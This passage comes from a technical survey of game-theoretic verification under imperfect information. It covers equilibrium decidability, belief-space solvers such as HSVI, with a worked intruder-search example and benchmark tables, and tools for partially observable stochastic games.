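Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, in *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, study Nash equilibria directly, in games without chance or rewards. Each player controls some true-or-false variables, sees some of the others, and wants a formula about the infinite run of the game to be true. Whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium is undecidable with three or more players, but decidable in doubly exponential time with two.

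The proof starts from a design problem already known to be undecidable, in which several components read different inputs from their environment and must together meet a specification whatever the inputs are. Gutierrez and colleagues turn the components and the environment into players in a game, and add two players who play matching pennies, except that both win if the components meet the specification. If the components fail, one of these two players always wants to change its coin, so there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the components can always meet the specification. Gutierrez and colleagues then combine the roles so that three players are enough.

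This argument depends on deterministic strategies. Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to the randomised strategies that PRISM-games computes. But for games with chance and no deadline, the result of Madani, Hanks and Condon rules out a general algorithm for equilibrium values, since a POMDP is a POSG with one player.

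Hiding information can also make a model more realistic. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a casino that picks one side of a coin and a gambler who then guesses which. Each wants to win infinitely often. If the gambler can see the coin, the game has equilibria in which the gambler always wins. If the coin is hidden, those equilibria disappear, and in all the remaining ones both sides keep winning some of the time.

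### Public observations

If all players see the same observations and each other's past actions, they share a belief. Backward induction then works as it does in a CSG, with one bimatrix game for each belief instead of each state. The continuum of beliefs remains, but the players don't have to reason about what the others have seen.

The two defenders with separate alarms do better if they share what they hear. If they tell each other and disconnect only when both alarms have sounded, each gets 0.32 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.28 on average, because the probability that there is an intrusion and both alarms sound is 0.32, and the probability that there is no intrusion and both sound is 0.02. Each gets 0 if the two alarms stay private, and 0.2 if there is one common alarm instead.

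Players have to share information promptly to keep the problem tractable. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues describe an algorithm for players who exchange information every K steps, but its number of states grows doubly exponentially with K. They also mention a tractable algorithm for players who share everything at every step, even if the information takes one step to arrive.

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged for several classes of problems with a common goal, probably because players who can't share everything without a penalty also have to plan what to say and when. They also found easier classes, in which players with separate tasks don't affect each other's movements or observations. For some problems in which the players have to reach a goal, they give polynomial-time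 algorithms.

### One side that sees everything

When only one of two players lacks information, the other can work out what that player knows, so there is only one belief to track. In games without probabilities, this belief is the set of states that are still possible. *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (2023) describes a construction from 1984 that turns each such set into a state of a new game, which both players can fully observe. If a robot is hidden in one of 16 cells, there are at most 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 such sets.

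The new game can be exponentially larger than the original. According to *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007), solving games in which a player wants to reach a target is P-complete with perfect information and EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information, so some games with imperfect information require exponential time.

The construction fails if two players on the same side receive separate inputs, which is the undecidable design problem again. It can be extended if the players' information forms a chain, where each player sees everything the next one sees. For games without chance, *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) proves that the existence of a Nash equilibrium is decidable when the players' observations form such a chain.

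### Players with limited memory

A player who reacts only to its latest observation has far fewer strategies. With two actions and two observations, it has four deterministic strategies, no matter how long the game lasts. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that finding good strategies of this type for players with a common goal is NP-complete, as it is for a single player. An algorithm can guess the strategies and check them in polynomial time because each is a short table.

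A defender with no memory can't count alarms, so it has to treat the first alarm after a quiet night the same way as the fifth in a row, although the beliefs in the two cases are very different.

A memoryless strategy can also be long. In the games of Gutierrez and colleagues, a player who sees 20 true-or-false variables needs a table with about a million rows. They solve the problem for memoryless strategies in nondeterministic exponential time. If they instead limit strategies to polynomial size relative to the game, they can solve it in polynomial space.

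Restricting strategies to finite memory can make an undecidable problem decidable, even with no bound on the amount of memory. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) shows this for a single player who wants the highest possible long-run average reward with probability 1. Deciding whether some finite-memory strategy achieves this is EXPTIME-complete, but the problem is undecidable if strategies may use infinite memory.

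With limited memory, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. The standard proof that every finite game has one relies on players being able to pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. A player who forgets its own past choices can't do this, so the proof doesn't apply. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether an equilibrium exists in such games is ∃ℝ-hard, like the exact question about memoryless equilibria with full observation.

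## Which games with hidden states can existing tools solve?

Published solvers handle hidden states best in games with a single player, or with two opponents, one of whom sees everything. Even these games have to be small. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) reports solutions for games with up to 4,656 states, while PRISM-games can check zero-sum properties of fully observed games with millions of states. When both sides have private information and separate goals, the results are mostly approximation theorems and solutions to simplified poker.

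### One player

Norman, Parker and Zou added partial observation to PRISM in 2017, using a grid of beliefs. The tool computes values at the grid points and interpolates between them. For example, the defender from the previous section has one decision left, with a cost of 2 for reinstalling or 5b on average for doing nothing. With grid points at multiples of 0.25, the interpolated cost at b = 0.4 is 1.7, but the true cost is 2. The interpolated cost is never too high, because the true cost curve is concave. The cost of any specific plan is an upper bound, since the defender can achieve it. The tool therefore returns a lower and an upper bound on the true cost.

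Newer tools avoid covering the whole belief space. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, explores beliefs that the player can reach from the start. PAYNT searches for small controllers with limited memory, and SAYNT combines the two approaches. Finding a controller shows that its probability of success is achievable, but a higher probability may still be possible.

*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adds the missing upper bound. Its program, HSVI-RP, found better lower bounds than PAYNT and SAYNT on many test problems. On four of them, SAYNT found a near-optimal solution within 377 seconds but kept running until the time limit because it had no way to confirm that the solution was near-optimal. HSVI-RP could stop because its upper and lower bounds met.

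The bounds don't always meet. On a set of drone problems, the upper bound stayed too loose to guide the search. Convergence can also be slow on large problems that need long runs. No program can make the bounds meet on every model, because approximating the best probability of reaching a target is undecidable in general.

### One side sees everything

In the games of Horák and colleagues, two players have opposite goals, and rewards are discounted, so later rewards count for less. Player 1 sees only observations, while player 2 sees everything except player 1's current choice. This assumption is useful in security, because a defence that works against such a well-informed attacker also works against one who knows less.

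Their algorithm, *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. The lower bound is a list of plans for player 1, each with its guaranteed value in every state. The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each with an upper bound on its value, and the algorithm interpolates between them.

A small game shows how one iteration works. An intruder is on server A or server B. In each round, the defender checks A, checks B or does nothing, while the intruder chooses which server to occupy next. Finding the intruder is worth 1 in the first round, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third, and so on. The defender initially believes with probability 0.7 that the intruder is on A.

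The algorithm gets its first upper bound by solving the fully observed game. A defender who sees the intruder catches it immediately, so this bound is 1. The first lower bound is 0.833, the value of choosing among the three actions at random, which finds the intruder with probability 1/3 per round.

1. At belief 0.7, the algorithm solves a one-round game, with the lower bound as the value of all later rounds. Checking A is best and is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.925. The algorithm stores this plan's value in each state, which is 1 if the intruder is on A and 0.75 if it is on B.
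2. The same calculation with the upper bound gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.97.
3. The algorithm moves to a later belief, chosen by how likely it is and how far apart its bounds are. The game goes on only if the check finds nothing. If the intruder chose its next server at random, the new belief is 0.5.
4. At belief 0.5, tossing a coin between the servers gives a lower bound of 0.875. For the upper bound, the intruder can steer the defender's next belief to 0.7, where the limit is now 0.97, so the new limit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.937.
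5. The algorithm returns to belief 0.7 and repeats the calculation with the improved bounds.

| Update | Belief | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| Step 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Step 5 | 0.7 | 0.936 | 0.953 |

The true value is about 0.945. A full run would usually follow the failed checks several rounds deeper before turning back.

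### What the theory guarantees

Horák and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the algorithm stops with bounds at most ε apart at the initial belief. They also show how to turn the bounds into strategies that form an ε-NE.

The proof gives little idea of the running time. It uses the fact that only finitely many beliefs can be at least a certain distance apart. In the two-server game with ε = 0.01, the limit is about 40,000 beliefs at each of roughly 70 depths, and it grows exponentially with the number of states. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), which extends the algorithm to games that restrict the players' actions, also describes its worst-case bound as conservative for discount factors close to 1.

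A defender also needs more than the belief to play well. At belief 0.5, checking A is as good as checking B, but an intruder can beat a defender who always checks A by moving to B. The belief depends on an assumption about how the intruder moves, which the intruder may violate. Horák and colleagues therefore have player 1 track a guaranteed value for every state and choose only strategies that preserve those guarantees.

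### Pursuit, intrusion and patrolling

Horák and colleagues timed the algorithm on three kinds of games, on a single processor core. The largest payoff or loss was typically 100, and they counted a run as solved when the bounds were at most 1 apart.

| Game | States | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3-by-3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 s |
| Pursuit, 3-by-7 grid | not reported | not reported | 10,267 s |
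| Pursuit, 3-by-8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | gap of 1.245 after 10 hours |
| Intrusion, three guards | 4,656 | 121,239 | 560 s |
| Intrusion, two guards | 964 | 9,633 | 640 s |
| Patrolling, 17 targets, 3-step attacks | at most 856 | at most 6,409 | 305.5 s |
| Patrolling, 17 targets, 4-step attacks | at most 856 | at most 6,409 | 70% solved within 10 hours |

In the pursuit games, two jointly controlled pursuers search for an evader they can't see. Adding four columns to the grid makes the game take more than 2,000 times as long to solve.

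In the intrusion games, an attacker tries to cross two zones that guards patrol, and can pause to remove its traces. The game with two guards has about a fifth as many states as the game with three but takes longer to solve. Horák and colleagues attribute this to a lone guard in the first zone, which makes the coordination problem harder. As with fully observed games, the number of states alone predicts running time poorly.

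In the patrolling games, a patroller has three or four steps to reach a target after an attack begins, but doesn't know whether or where one has begun. For the four-step games that the algorithm didn't solve, the average gap after ten hours was 3.77.

These runs also allow a comparison with full observation, because each begins by solving the fully observed version of the same game. Updating the two bounds and removing redundant entries from them typically took about 85% of the time, and solving the fully observed game was one of several tasks in the remaining 15%. However, solving it more accurately can speed up the whole run. On the pursuit games, using a tolerance of 0.025 instead of 1 for the initial calculations made the run about ten times faster.

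A rougher comparison is with the robots on the 8-by-8 grid, a fully observed game with 3,970 states. PRISM-games solved its zero-sum games in about 4 seconds, whereas the pursuit game with 3,171 states was still unsolved after ten hours. The games and stopping rules differ, but not by enough to explain the difference in time.

*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomásek et al., 2021) removes discounting for games that continue until a target is reached. Its algorithm solves depth-limited versions of the game, and the paper derives the depth needed for any chosen precision. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) stores the bounds more compactly. Horák and colleagues report that this approach scales further on a cybersecurity problem but loses the theoretical guarantees.

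### Agents that see through a neural network

The games discussed so far have finitely many states, but a vehicle's position is continuous. Yan and colleagues adapted HSVI to their one-sided games with neural perception, which allow continuous positions.

Their method relies on the network having only finitely many outputs. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian as "near" below 4.3 metres and "far" otherwise, and the car moves 2 metres closer per step. After one step, the network will report "near" if the distance is now below 6.3 metres, and after two steps if it is now below 8.3 metres. The algorithm divides the space at exactly these points, while a grid of one-metre cells would misplace every boundary. In a real network the regions are irregular polyhedra, and each step of the calculation can split them further.

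Within each region, a plan has a constant value, so linear programs can again compute the bounds. The algorithm stops with bounds at most ε apart if the game has a value and its movements and rewards also divide into regions. The implementation represents a belief as a weighted list of exact positions, and it may need many of them to approximate a continuous belief well.

In one example, a pursuer uses a network to estimate which of nine cells it is in. Yan and colleagues trained a more precise network and a coarser one. With the coarser network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged its position, and the evader exploited this. In the other example, a vehicle approaches a crossing and a network classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The program found a safe strategy in many cases, but it could not find one that was always safe from one starting point, where the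 network detected the pedestrian's intention late.

These results come from simulated runs of the computed strategies, so they illustrate the method but do not measure how often a real vehicle would be safe. Yan and colleagues report that the method requires a lot of computation because of its operations on polyhedra.

When players can observe the full state, tools can handle players with separate goals. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a prototype for a game in which two aircraft receive advice from neural networks and choose how to accelerate. The prototype computes equilibria over a fixed number of steps. Unlike PRISM-games, it finds the equilibrium with the largest sum of the players' payoffs over the whole period from a given starting state. In this equilibrium, the aircraft reach a safe separation sooner than a zero-sum analysis would predict.

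### Private information on both sides

If both players lack information but all observations are public, each can reconstruct the other's belief. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský (2019) closely approximated the values of zero-sum games of this kind with hundreds of states.

In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) rewrote zero-sum games with private observations as equivalent games to which HSVI applies. They proved that their solver reaches an ε-optimal solution in finite time.

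### Private information and separate goals

A game with a deadline can be written out as a tree of all possible plays, so solvers developed for poker can compute its equilibria. The tree grows exponentially with the deadline, and even small trees are hard when there are more than two players. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) computes exact equilibria by writing the equilibrium conditions as quadratic constraints. Gurobi, a general optimiser, divides the ranges of the variables into smaller parts and solves an easier problem in each. The test game is three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and one round of betting. Ganzfried derived limits on some of the variables to speed up the search, but the tightest limits did not consistently give the fastest search.

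Faster poker algorithms improve strategies through repeated play, but they only approximate a solution. When players have separate goals, these algorithms are only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept than the correlated equilibrium described earlier. An analyst can still check how close a result is to a Nash equilibrium by computing how much each player could gain by deviating. *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) estimates that this check takes about as much computation as one iteration of the solver, and derives a bound on the gap from equilibrium that doesn't require the check. On two-player variants of six-card Leduc poker, one solver with trained settings reached a gap of 0.00001 in 96% of cases, compared with 16% for PCFR+, the same method without training.

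For games without a deadline, *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives a theoretical bound. It replaces the game with a truncated one that has finitely many states, and proves that a Nash equilibrium of the truncated game is an ε-NE of the original, under several assumptions. The formula for ε simplifies to

ε = 2r̄ / (1 − δ)² · (4f + 4δg + max fᵢ),

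where r̄ is a bound on the rewards, δ is the discount factor, and f, g and fᵢ depend on the truncation length. With r̄ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the factor in front is 200, so the terms in brackets have to be at most 0.0005 to guarantee ε = 0.1. At δ = 0.99, the factor is 20,000.

The truncated game is a discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, but the number of actions makes it hard to solve with the methods for CSGs. In such a construction, an action is a *prescription*, a rule that assigns a choice to each thing the player might privately know. If a defender privately knows its last two binary alarm readings and has two choices, there are 2⁴ = 16 prescriptions. With three readings there are 2⁸ = 256. The SMT solver behind PRISM-games is already slow at 16 actions on each side.

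### Model checkers without memory or probabilities

Some model checkers reduce the computation by restricting the strategies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list one of them, MCMAS-SLK, among the tools for concurrent games without chance. It checks formulas about what agents can achieve and what they know. Its agents see only part of the state and choose each action based only on what they currently see.

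Such a tool can miss simple solutions. Suppose a screen shows an agent a code of 0 or 1, then goes blank, and the agent has to enter the code. An agent without memory sees the same blank screen in both cases and always enters the same digit, so the tool reports that the agent can't be sure of succeeding. One bit of memory would be enough, and the modeller can add it to the agent's view, but adding k bits multiplies the number of possible views by up to 2ᵏ.

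If the tool finds that a group of memoryless agents can reach its goal whatever the others do, agents with memory can too, because they can ignore what they remember. If it finds that the group can't, agents with memory still might. An equilibrium between memoryless players may no longer be one when players can remember past observations, because memory may give a player a profitable deviation. The tool also doesn't support probabilities, so it can't represent an alarm that is correct 80% of the time or compute the defender's belief from it.
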